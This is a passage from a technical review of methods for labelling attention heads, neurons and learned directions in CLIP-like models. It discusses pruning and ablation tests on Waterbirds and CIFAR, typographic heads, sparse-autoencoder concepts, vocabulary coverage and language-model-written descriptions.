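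Agreement between methods is also useful evidence. TextSpan describes head 3 of layer 22 with "A jacket", "A helmet", "A scarf" and "A table". SITH, which works from the weights and uses ConceptNet, describes that head's strongest writing directions with trousers, sleeves, tables and parts of the body. Both methods also find letters in head 11 of layer 23. These themes therefore cannot come solely from the ImageNet photographs or solely from the choice of vocabulary. However, both methods use CLIP's text encoder and final projection, so they would share any errors from these.

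A more direct way to test what the head represents would be to paste the same object onto several backgrounds and compare the head's outputs. If a "location" head responds to location, its output should change with the background and stay much the same when the object changes.

### The Concept Consistency Score

Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, measured how well a head's descriptions fit together. They ran TextSpan on the last four layers of six CLIP models and kept five descriptions per head. They labelled five heads by hand and gave these to ChatGPT as examples for labelling the rest. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet then judged whether each description fitted its head's label. A head's Concept Consistency Score is the number of its descriptions that all three models accept, from 0 to 5.

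The large model trained on LAION data had the highest share of heads with a score of 5, at 33% (21 of 64). The lowest share was 17%, in a small OpenAI model. To check the judges, one researcher rated 100 descriptions by hand. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was above 0.8.

The score uses no images or vectors once TextSpan has produced the descriptions. Like SITH's coherence rating, it measures whether the descriptions are consistent with one another. Vague labels also score well, because almost anything fits them. Four of the 21 heads with a perfect score are labeled "Descriptive", "Descriptions" or "Visual". In Gandelsman and colleagues' published lists for the same model, the descriptions for one of these four heads include "ornate cathedral", "Image with a seagull", "A clover" and "Futuristic space exploration". The counting head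 has a clear theme but is not among the 21.

The result also depends heavily on who judges. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) had earlier counted by hand the heads with at least three descriptions that fitted the label. They found 14.5% for a small model trained on the DataComp dataset and 56% for the large LAION model. Adding up the later scores of 3, 4 and 5 gives 63% and 84% for the same two models. The labels may have changed between the two studies, so the choice of judges may not explain the whole difference. But the difference is large enough to undermine the earlier study's conclusion that larger models are easier to interpret. By the later scores, OpenAI's large model has a smaller share of such heads than either of its small ones.

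### Pruning the high-scoring heads

Madasu and colleagues then tested whether consistent heads matter more to the model's performance by setting the attention weights of selected heads to zero and measuring zero-shot accuracy. The table gives their results for CIFAR-100 and the number of heads in each group.

| Model | Heads scoring 5 | Heads scoring 0 or 1 | Accuracy intact (%) | Without heads scoring 5 | Without heads scoring 0 or 1 |
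|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, OpenAI | 8 | 4 | 65.08 | 56.07 | 62.39 |
| ViT-B-32, DataComp | 11 | 8 | 54.95 | 53.14 | 53.72 |
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 10 | 4 | 68.22 | 51.70 | 65.38 |
| ViT-B-16, LAION | 13 | 6 | 76.92 | 65.55 | 72.51 |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 16 | 11 | 78.28 | 75.66 | 77.55 |
| ViT-L-14, LAION | 21 | 3 | 83.37 | 80.07 | 83.25 |

Removing the high-scoring heads always reduced accuracy more than removing the low-scoring ones, but there were always more of them. The drop per head was still larger in all six models, though only slightly in the DataComp model and ViT-B-16 trained on LAION. On CIFAR-10, however, removing the LAION-trained ViT-B-16's six low-scoring heads reduced accuracy from 82.82% to 75.38%, while removing its 13 high-scoring heads reduced it only to 78.91%.

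To control for the number of heads, Madasu and colleagues also removed the same number of heads at random from the rest, averaging the results over five draws. Removing the high-scoring heads still had a larger effect, though the gap was smaller in the larger models. But this comparison doesn't control for depth. In OpenAI's ViT-B-16, which had the largest drop, six of the ten high-scoring heads are in the last layer. A random draw of ten from the other heads would include fewer than two from that layer on average. Heads in the last layer may matter more simply because no later attention layer can compensate for their loss.

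Even with perfect controls, a fall in general accuracy would show only that the removed heads matter, not that their labels are right. A test on Country-211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, gives better evidence about the labels. In ViT-B-16, removing the heads labelled as location lowered accuracy from 22.81% to 14.09%, while removing heads with unrelated labels, such as animals, had little effect. The published list for this model has one head labelled "Locations" and one labelled "Animals", both in the last layer. If these were the heads removed, the comparison is well matched, and the difference is good evidence that the model uses the head labelled "Locations" for location.

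The same test with objects is less convincing. On CIFAR-10, removing the object heads of a ViT-B-32 model lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 86.02%, compared with 87.02% for location heads and 87.22% for colour heads. Both versions of that model have more heads labelled as objects than as locations or colours, which could explain a gap of about one point.

Madasu and colleagues also conclude that high-scoring heads contribute to social bias. They measured how unevenly pictures of people from different groups matched prompts about occupations, and found that pruning the high-scoring heads usually reduced the imbalance. In OpenAI's ViT-B-16, their measure fell from 64.61 to 55.55 for race in the FairFace collection, but rose from 0.81 to 2.03 for gender in another collection. They do not report the effect of pruning random heads in these tests, so the reduction may not be specific to heads with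 consistent descriptions.

### Removing location on Waterbirds

The best-known test of use comes from Gandelsman and colleagues' work with Waterbirds, a dataset of photographed birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. CLIP often misclassifies birds shown on the wrong kind of background, apparently because it uses the background as a clue. If some heads supply the location, removing them should reduce these errors.

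Gandelsman and colleagues read TextSpan's descriptions, assigned each head a role by hand, and mean-ablated the direct contributions of every head labelled as geolocation or image location. As a baseline, they removed ten random heads and kept the best result from five trials. The table shows worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

| Model | Intact (%) | Location heads removed (%) | Best random ablation (%) |
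|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.7 | 72.9 | 57.7 |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2 | 43.3 | 37.0 |

Worst-group accuracy rises by 25 points on ViT-L and only six on ViT-H, but it depends both on how much the background matters and on whether the model favours one kind of bird in general. The results for the individual groups can separate these effects. For each kind of bird, the accuracy on the right background minus the accuracy on the wrong one would be zero if the model ignored the background.

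| Model | Waterbirds: gap before | Waterbirds: gap after | Landbirds: gap before | Landbirds: gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 22.6 | −1.1 | 50.5 | 36.8 |
| ViT-L-14 | 26.9 | 14.3 | 47.1 | 22.0 |
| ViT-H-14 | 32.6 | 19.0 | 25.4 | 10.1 |

All six gaps shrank, and they shrank by about the same proportion in ViT-H as in ViT-L. Accuracy on ViT-H's worst group stayed low mainly because the model answered "landbird" more often. Its accuracy on landbirds rose on both backgrounds, while its accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 69.8% to 62.3%. Judged by the gaps, the labels predicted the effect of the ablation in all three models. The remaining gaps also show that much of the background information still affects the answer in ways the ablation did not remove.

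### What random ablation controls for

Random ablation tests whether removing arbitrary heads would also help. This is a real concern, since the best random trial on ViT-L raised worst-group accuracy by ten points. The model's worst group was landbirds over water, so any change that made it answer "landbird" more often would have raised worst-group accuracy without reducing its reliance on the background. Removing the location heads had a more specific effect, because it also raised accuracy on waterbirds over land, from 66.2% to 77.8%, while accuracy on the two groups whose backgrounds match the bird changed by at most one point.

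But the location heads differ from a random set of heads in more than their labels. They may be more numerous, lie in different layers or contribute more to the output. Random ablation also can't separate location from other properties of a background. Removing a head that responds to greenery or the texture of water would produce the same improvement, even if "Photo taken in Seoul, South Korea" described that head poorly. A stricter control would remove the same number of heads with equally clear but unrelated roles, such as colour or letters, matched by layer and by the size of their effect on ImageNet. Reporting the gaps for the random trials would also help.

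Gentile and colleagues repeated the experiment on ViT-L with individual writing directions. Since a person can't easily read 4,096 descriptions, they had GPT-5-mini rate each one from 1 to 5 for how strongly it related to background or location. They then set the singular value to zero for every direction whose description was rated 3 or higher.

| ViT-L-14 | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
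|---|---|---|
| Intact | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random singular values removed, average of five runs | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| TextSpan's location heads set to zero | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| SITH's location directions set to zero | 82.7 | 70.6 |

SITH does slightly better than TextSpan here but still worse than TextSpan's original 72.9%, probably because setting a head to zero also removes its average contribution, which mean-ablation preserves. This explanation is uncertain because a caption in the original study also describes its operation as zeroing. Gentile and colleagues chose zero because computing an average would require images. The two random baselines aren't comparable either, since one is the best of five trials with whole heads and the other is an average over scattered singular values.

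The interventions also differ in what they remove. Gandelsman and colleagues changed only the direct contributions to the final vector, so later layers still received the location heads' output. Changing singular values or attention weights also alters the input to every later layer. If changing a head's direct contribution has an effect, the final answer depends on what that head adds to the final vector. The effect of changing the weights also includes the head's influence through later layers.

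Gentile and colleagues tried the same kind of editing on unsafe content, with much less success. To make unsafe queries retrieve the matching safe items, they set the singular values of strongly unsafe directions to zero and those of moderately unsafe ones to −1, which reverses their effect. With unsafe captions as queries, the safe image was among the top ten results in 29.3% of cases before the edit and 29.5% after. With unsafe images as queries, the figure rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. This experiment provides little evidence that the model depends on the labelled directions for unsafe content. The labels could still be right, because the edit left the text encoder unchanged and other components may carry the same information.

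They also strengthened directions whose descriptions related to a task and weakened the others. This raised accuracy on flowers from 76.5% to 77.5% and on textures from 50.1% to 50.9%, while scaling directions at random lowered both slightly. The gains are small, but they are what we would expect if the descriptions were correct.

### Heads and neurons with several roles

The successful experiments use components with clear labels, which many components lack. In the large LAION model, ten of the 64 heads have fewer than three descriptions that fit their label. TextSpan's descriptions of head 4 in layer 21 include dogs, a bridge and the letter R.

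A head with a mixed list of descriptions can still have a clear role. Head 0 of layer 23 is labelled "Materials" and gets a middling consistency score of 3. SITH describes this head's strongest writing directions with leather, steel and paper, which suggests that the head specialises in materials and that TextSpan's five descriptions were a poor sample. Heads whose lists remain mixed under both methods are best labelled "unknown". They don't count against the location heads, but they mean that the labelled heads explain only part of the model.

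Neurons are a harder case, because their descriptions usually contain unrelated concepts even when the method works well. No single word fully describes such a neuron, but the full list can be used to make correct predictions. Gandelsman and colleagues looked for neurons that combine a class with an unrelated concept, then generated images containing that concept. CLIP assigned these images to the wrong class at a significant rate. If the odd combinations were only an artefact of matching pursuit, they would be unlikely to predict the model's mistakes.

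Removing a correctly labelled neuron may have no visible effect, because other neurons can compensate. So while an ablation that changes behaviour in the predicted way is evidence for a label, a lack of change is only weak evidence against it.

### Labels that cover only part of a head

A label may also describe only the largest component of what a head does. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, examined this for the 64 late heads of the large OpenCLIP model. TextSpan chose five general sentences for each head in the usual way. Orthogonal matching pursuit then chose five from the same vocabulary for the head's first principal component alone. The agreement between the two sets is

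$$Z=\frac{|\text{sim}-\mu|}{\sigma}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity between the two sets, μ is the average similarity between TextSpan's choices and the whole vocabulary, and σ is the corresponding standard deviation.

For head 8 of layer 22, the letters head, Z was almost 5 and the two sets were nearly identical. For head 8 of layer 20, Z was lower and the descriptions differed substantially, although they had some broad themes in common. Maiorca concludes that the first component holds nearly all the essential information about some heads' roles, while other heads' roles are spread over several components. (Because of the absolute value, unusually low similarity would also count as high agreement, so the score needs to be read alongside the descriptions.)

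In late layers, the first component accounts for only about 10% of a head's variance on average, so a label based on it could leave most of the head's variation undescribed. This matters for the Waterbirds experiment, where removing a "location" head also removed everything else the head contributed. SITH's version removes only the directions with a location label and keeps the rest of the head. It reached slightly higher accuracy than removing whole heads in the same way, so the directions labeled as location seem to be the ones that mattered.

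The largest component can also change with the images. Maiorca computed each head's principal components on ImageNet and on 13 other sets of images, then paired the most similar components and measured how well they matched. Early heads had almost the same components on every set, but the components of late heads varied much more. One late head, which specialises in shades of grey, had very different components for ImageNet's photographs and for a collection of black-and-white sketches of the same classes. A head that specialises in numbers stood out on two collections of digits.

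Gentile and colleagues find that many of SITH's labels match TextSpan's. SITH works from the weights, so for heads where the two agree, the choice of ImageNet is unlikely to explain the label. Where they disagree, a label found on ImageNet needs checking again before anyone uses it on sketches or satellite images.

### Heads that respond to written text

A photograph of a shop can match "bakery" because of the bread in the window or the sign above it. A head that responded only to the sign could pass the image-retrieval test for bakeries, and a reader would wrongly conclude that it responds to food. Such heads exist; for example, when Gentile and colleagues retrieved images for the letters head in layer 23, the descriptions corresponded to letters in the images' watermarks. Text can also override the rest of the picture, so CLIP classifies a picture of a cat as a goose if "Goose" is printed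 over it.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, developed a way to find these heads without descriptions. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns separate features for each head in the last fifth of the layers. They then scored the heads in two ways:

- The Clarity Score is the average similarity, in CLIP's joint space, between the images that activate a feature. It is low for features that respond to writing, because those images may have nothing in common except the text.
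- The Text Attribution Score measures how much of a feature's activation comes from patches where the researchers had inserted text.

The two scores picked out largely the same heads. In those heads, Liu and colleagues redirected the class token's attention from the image patches to the class token itself, which prevents the heads from passing on the picture's content. The table shows how often CLIP then named the object correctly, averaged over five models. The last three columns give results for collections of pictures with misleading text.

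| Heads suppressed | Clean ImageNet-100 (%) | RTA-100 (%) | Disentangling (%) | PAINT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Chosen by Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Chosen by Text Attribution Score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |
| Chosen by Clarity Score, suppressed only when unusually active | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 |

This is strong evidence that the model uses the heads in their supposed role, because suppressing them had the specific effect expected from that role. The model recognized objects much better when there was misleading text and matched images to the written word less often, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by a point or less on average. In the largest model, accuracy on clean pictures fell by 2.9 points, but suppressing heads only when they were unusually active reduced the drop to 0.4.

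The same intervention could help check other labels. If a head's best images for "bakery" still show bakeries after the signs are painted over, the description probably refers to the shop's appearance. The check is also worth running on heads that Liu and colleagues did not select, because their threshold picks out only the extreme cases in each layer. Many of the heads in between may respond to both the bread and the sign.

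## What a fixed vocabulary leaves out

The tests in the previous section all start with a description that a method picked from a list. If the right description is not on the list, the tests can at best reject the wrong one. A vocabulary's coverage is the extent to which sums of its entries, with positive weights, can reconstruct the directions to be described.

A fixed vocabulary can fail to cover a concept for three reasons. The word for it may be missing from the list. The concept may have no short name, so no list of words and short phrases could include it. Or the word may be on the list, but the text encoder gives it a vector far from those of the images it describes. All three can lead to the same odd description, but a longer list fixes only the first.

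### Missing words, missing names and misplaced words

A missing entry does little harm when a combination of other entries can replace it. Gentile and colleagues give the example of a red-apple direction and a vocabulary that has only "red" and "apple". Suppose the direction lies halfway between the two text vectors, which have a cosine similarity of 0.2. Either word alone then has a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the direction and leaves 40% of its squared length unexplained, while the sum of the two reproduces it exactly. Matching pursuit and COMP can therefore represent this direction without an entry for it, though the reader still has to guess that both words belong to the same object.

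Some concepts need a phrase rather than a single word. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) found two directions in CLIP that both got the name "tree" from a list of single words. Christmas trees activated one, and trees in fields activated the other. Adding phrases to the list changed the names to "christmas tree" and "tree in field". Other concepts may need a full sentence, or may be combinations of visual features that nobody has needed to name.

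A feature can also get the wrong label when the right word is already in the vocabulary, and this is harder to fix than a missing word. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains a version of CLIP with sparse features and names each feature by the words that activate it most. Its list of 98,619 words very probably includes "British", but for a feature whose top images show British currency, buildings and food, the top words are mostly the names of cities. Someone who saw only these words would conclude that the feature responds to cities, and adding more words to the list would not correct this. Many other geographical features have the same problem.

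To tell these failures apart, one can add the suspected word or phrase to the vocabulary and check whether the match improves. If it doesn't, one can average the vectors of photographs that show the concept, subtract the general image average, and compare the result with the direction. If the photographs match the direction and the text does not, the problem is probably in the text encoder.

### What the unexplained remainder contains

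The remainder (a vector minus its reconstruction) can contain concepts that the vocabulary lacks. It can also reflect differences between the two encoders, which is why Peirone and colleagues do not require exact reconstruction in GRACE.

The size of the remainder therefore doesn't show how much meaning is missing. If the text direction for "beach" is 40 degrees away from the direction that beaches add to an image vector, the correct word leaves sin² 40°, or 41%, of that direction's squared length unexplained, although a reader who sees "beach" has missed nothing. If the image vectors of two duck species have a cosine similarity of 0.95, and a vocabulary can rebuild only the first, using it for the second leaves 10% of the squared length unexplained, but that 10% contains everything that distinguishes the two.

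A better test is to train a simple classifier on the remainders to predict some property that the selected words don't mention. If the classifier succeeds, the remainders contain that information. The test only covers properties that someone thought to check, which is one reason to learn directions from the data without starting from words.

### Learning directions first

Rao and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder. Their method, DN-CBM, first learns directions from CLIP's image vectors, then names them, and finally uses the named directions as a concept bottleneck. For an image vector a, the autoencoder computes

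$$z_j=\max(0,\;e_j\cdot a),\qquad \hat a=\sum_j z_j\,p_j$$

and training adjusts all the vectors e and p to minimise

$$\|\hat a-a\|^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

This is nearly SpLiCE's objective, except that the autoencoder learns its directions p and the rule for computing their weights, instead of using fixed text vectors. For a version of CLIP with 1,024-number vectors, Rao and colleagues learned 8,192 directions from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, using only the images. They then named each direction with the word whose text vector was closest to it, choosing from the 20,000 most frequent English words.

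In a test of the names, 22 people viewed the images that most strongly activated 15 learned directions and 9 of CLIP's original output dimensions. They rated whether the images shared a recognisable concept and whether the name fitted it. The learned directions generally scored higher on both. Ratings for a shared concept fell as the cosine similarity between direction and name fell, and the images for some of the directions with the lowest similarity had no evident common concept. The study tested only five directions from each of three similarity ranges, too few to estimate reliably how many of the 8,192 names are right.

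DN-CBM reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for a linear classifier on the original vectors. That accuracy doesn't depend on the concepts' names, so an experiment with Waterbirds gives better evidence about the names. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on images in which bird and background always matched, and limited it to five concepts per class. They then sorted the concepts by name into those about birds ("sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "gull", "ducks") and the rest ("forest", "clic", "landing", "beach", "canoeing").

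| Concepts kept | Landbirds on water (%) | Waterbirds on land (%) | All images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 71.3 | 57.5 | 82.8 |
| Bird concepts only | 86.6 | 71.3 | 89.4 |
| Other concepts only | 28.5 | 28.8 | 60.8 |

The names predicted which directions carried information about the bird and which about the background. "Clic" is evidently a poor name, but the direction it labels ended up in the right group.

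### The vocabulary returns at the naming step

An autoencoder can learn a direction for bridges even if "bridge" is not in the vocabulary, which is used only to name directions. Rao and colleagues had two directions named "bridge", one for arch bridges and one for suspension bridges. When they deleted the word from the vocabulary, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with prominent bridges of these kinds. When they instead added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge", each direction got its more precise name.

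Deleting "bridge" from the vocabulary changes neither the learned directions nor their weights, so the reconstruction is exactly as good as before. In SpLiCE, the same deletion would force the solver to rebuild the image from other words, and the reconstruction would probably get worse. When the directions are learned first, a missing word therefore leads to a wrong name rather than a poor reconstruction. The only numerical sign of a wrong name is a low cosine similarity between the direction and its name. Rao and colleagues found that names with higher similarity tended to be more accurate, so the similarity is worth reporting beside every name.

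Naming a direction with only its nearest word also brings back the problem of the red apple, whose direction would be called either "red" or "apple". Peirone and colleagues similarly argue that naming directions afterwards can produce labels that are too simple or too broad. A researcher could apply COMP to learned directions, but the result would still depend on the vocabulary and the text encoder.

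When the right vocabulary is known in advance, learning directions may not help. Rao and colleagues tested DN-CBM on scene photographs with 102 labelled attributes, using those attributes as the vocabulary. The overlap between predicted and labelled attributes (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) was 18.3%. Comparing the photographs directly with the attribute names in CLIP gave 22.0%, but the autoencoder had not been trained for these attributes.

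Learned directions also have limited coverage, which comes from the training images. Rao and colleagues found no directions for details such as the body parts of birds, which they attribute to the size and content of the training dataset, CC3M. The directions also inherit CLIP's associations. For example, one named "plane" was active for a photograph of an airport terminal.

### Directions for images and directions for text

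DN-CBM names directions learned from images by comparing them with vectors from the text encoder, so it has to make the comparison across the modality gap. Training on both kinds of vector doesn't remove the problem. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on image and caption vectors from CLIP and three other models, and found that almost every learned direction was active for images only or for text only.

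A direction for dogs in photographs and another for dogs in captions can still be closely related. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that many directions are almost perpendicular to the part of the space that separates images from text, so most of their content can be compared across the two modalities. To find related pairs, they compute a Bridge Score, which multiplies the cosine similarity of two directions by how strongly one is active for an image while the other is active for its caption. Captions that activate the text direction in a pair could supply phrases for naming the image direction.

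Other researchers treat the split as a fault of the autoencoder. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) proves that, under certain technical assumptions, a set of directions split in this way can always be replaced by an unsplit set that aligns images and text better. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) choose directions one at a time by matching pursuit and find more that respond to both images and text.

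### Whether the same directions appear again

Two autoencoders trained on the same vectors can learn different directions if their random starting weights differ. To measure this, researchers match the directions from the two runs one to one, choosing the pairs to maximize the average cosine similarity. That average is the stability of the directions, and a value of 1 means that both runs found the same set.

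Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders with 4,096 directions each on SigLIP 2's vectors. Stability was only 0.16 over all directions, but 0.92 over the 512 most active ones from each run, which account for about 99% of the total activation. The common directions are therefore fairly repeatable, but a name given to a rare direction may describe something that doesn't appear in the next run. Unfortunately, rare and specific concepts are also the ones that a list of frequent words is most likely to miss.

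Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured a stability of about 0.5 for a common type of autoencoder on DINOv2, an image-only model. Their proposed remedy requires every direction to be a weighted average of fixed reference points found by clustering the data. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute that this makes training more stable. Every run in the original comparison started from the same reference points, so the directions were identical before training. When Brzozowski and Chung used random starting points on a small language model, the average distance between two runs ended at about 0.35 with the constraint and 0.17 without it.

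They also found that stability scores can be too high if the vectors share a large common component. The cluster centres of DINOv2's vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.30, which fell to zero after they subtracted the mean.

A fixed vocabulary avoids instability, since the text encoder gives "bridge" the same vector every time. But Brzozowski and Chung's objection applies here too. Because this agreement is guaranteed from the start, it isn't evidence that the directions match anything in the model.

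### Measuring how far one set of concepts covers another

Rocchi and colleagues compare the concept cone of attributes that people chose with the cone of directions that an autoencoder learned. They train a concept bottleneck on labelled attributes, which gives one direction v_i per attribute, and then look for the sparse positive combination of learned directions v̂_i that comes closest to it. Coverage is the share of squared length that these combinations recover:

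$$\text{Cov}=\frac{\sum_i\|\hat v_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|v_i\|^2}$$

Because two cones can overlap even if no single directions match, they add several other measures:

- Geometric alignment takes each learned direction's highest correlation with any attribute direction and averages the results.
- Activation alignment does the same for how the concepts' activations vary across images.
- R² measures how well a linear map can predict all the attribute scores from the learned activations.
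- F1 compares the 20 most active concepts of each kind for every image, after matching each learned direction to an attribute.

The reference for CUB is 168 of the attributes that annotators recorded. The reference for ImageNet is 3,545 concepts that a vision-language model labelled, so the "human" side is partly machine-made. The image encoders are DINOv2 and two classifiers (ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16), not CLIP. The table compares trained autoencoders with untrained ones whose directions are random.

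| Encoder and dataset | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | R², trained | R², random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CUB | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

Random directions cover the attributes far better than learned ones. Rocchi and colleagues explain that training concentrates the directions in a smaller region, while random directions form a wider cone. With ResNet-50 on CUB, random directions covered 52% of the trained ones, but the trained ones covered only 10% of the random ones. The wide coverage of random directions is geometrically unsurprising, because these autoencoders have twice as many directions as dimensions, and the positive combinations of that many random directions have an even chance of reaching every point in the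 space.

Coverage also depends heavily on the number of directions. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, coverage rose from 0.03 to 0.94 as the autoencoder grew from 2,048 to 16,384 directions, while F1 stayed between 0.135 and 0.137. High coverage is therefore no more reliable than high reconstruction fidelity as a sign that the directions are meaningful.

R² separates trained from random directions, especially on ImageNet. On CUB it is high even for random directions, probably because thousands of arbitrary scores preserve most of what an image vector contains. The alignment between individual concepts is much weaker. The average of the two alignment measures was 0.083 for trained and 0.060 for random directions with ResNet-50 on CUB, and practically the same for both with ViT-B/16. Together, the learned directions contain most of the information about the attributes, but few correspond to a single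 attribute, so describing each with a single word will often oversimplify it.

Researchers could apply the same measures to a text vocabulary by replacing the learned directions with text directions and using an autoencoder's most stable directions as the reference.

### Having a language model write the descriptions

A fixed list can be avoided altogether if a language model writes new descriptions and CLIP scores them. Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024), in *If CLIP Could Talk*, introduced such a method, called EX2. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes those with a high reward more likely. For a description d of a class with images x₁ to x_n, the reward is

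$$R(d)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau\cos(x_i,d)-\beta\,\text{KL}$$

where τ is a scaling factor. The first term rewards descriptions whose text vectors lie close to the images. The KL term measures how far the language model has moved from its original behaviour, and penalising it keeps the text readable. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues trained Mistral-7B in this way for seven vision-language models on six datasets of birds, flowers, pets, dogs, cars and aircraft. The trained model then answered 25 questions about each class.

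In 33 of the 42 combinations, classifying images with the resulting descriptions was more accurate than using 80 standard templates. CLIP's accuracy on flowers rose from 63.31% to 73.65%. There were more templates than descriptions, so averaging over many prompts can't explain the gains.

Esfandiarpoor and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the descriptions into informative and uninformative, then sort the informative ones into visual and non-visual. (It agreed with a manual check in 86% and 88% of cases.) For CLIP on flowers, 55% of the descriptions were informative and 36% of those were visual, so about a fifth of all descriptions described the flower's appearance. The informative non-visual descriptions gave 73.54% accuracy and the visual ones 66.92%, although the visual set was smaller and so benefited less from averaging. The non-visual descriptions typically gave a species' habitat or family,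 which hand-built lists of visible attributes would leave out.

Uninformative text also helped. For EVA, another vision-language model, none of the descriptions of pets were informative, yet accuracy rose from 91.80% to 94.52%. SigLIP's descriptions often resembled website captions, such as an invitation to enlarge a photo. Adding "Click to enlarge." to an ordinary template raised SigLIP's accuracy on dogs from 77.23% to 78.24% but slightly lowered CLIP's. During training for SigLIP, one description of a Chihuahua changed from facts about the breed to a story about a pet named Huey.

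EX2 can therefore find phrases that no one would have put on a list, including names that need a whole sentence. It can't correct a text encoder that places words badly, because the reward comes from that encoder. If "click to enlarge" lies close to photographs in the joint space, training will favour it. Such phrases are useful for studying the encoder but less so for labelling what an image shows. The reward also doesn't depend on any other class, so training doesn't favour descriptions that distinguish one flower from another.

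The language model also has limits. Llama 2 7B failed to learn useful descriptions in early experiments. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues also warn that reinforcement learning is sensitive to its settings. When they weakened the KL penalty on birds and flowers, the share of informative descriptions fell in most cases.

EX2 describes classes of images. Replacing the image vectors in its reward with a head's writing direction, or with a direction learned by an autoencoder, would adapt it to describe parts of a model. The risk of chance matches would be greater than with even the longest fixed list. Running the same training on random directions would show how high chance matches can score.
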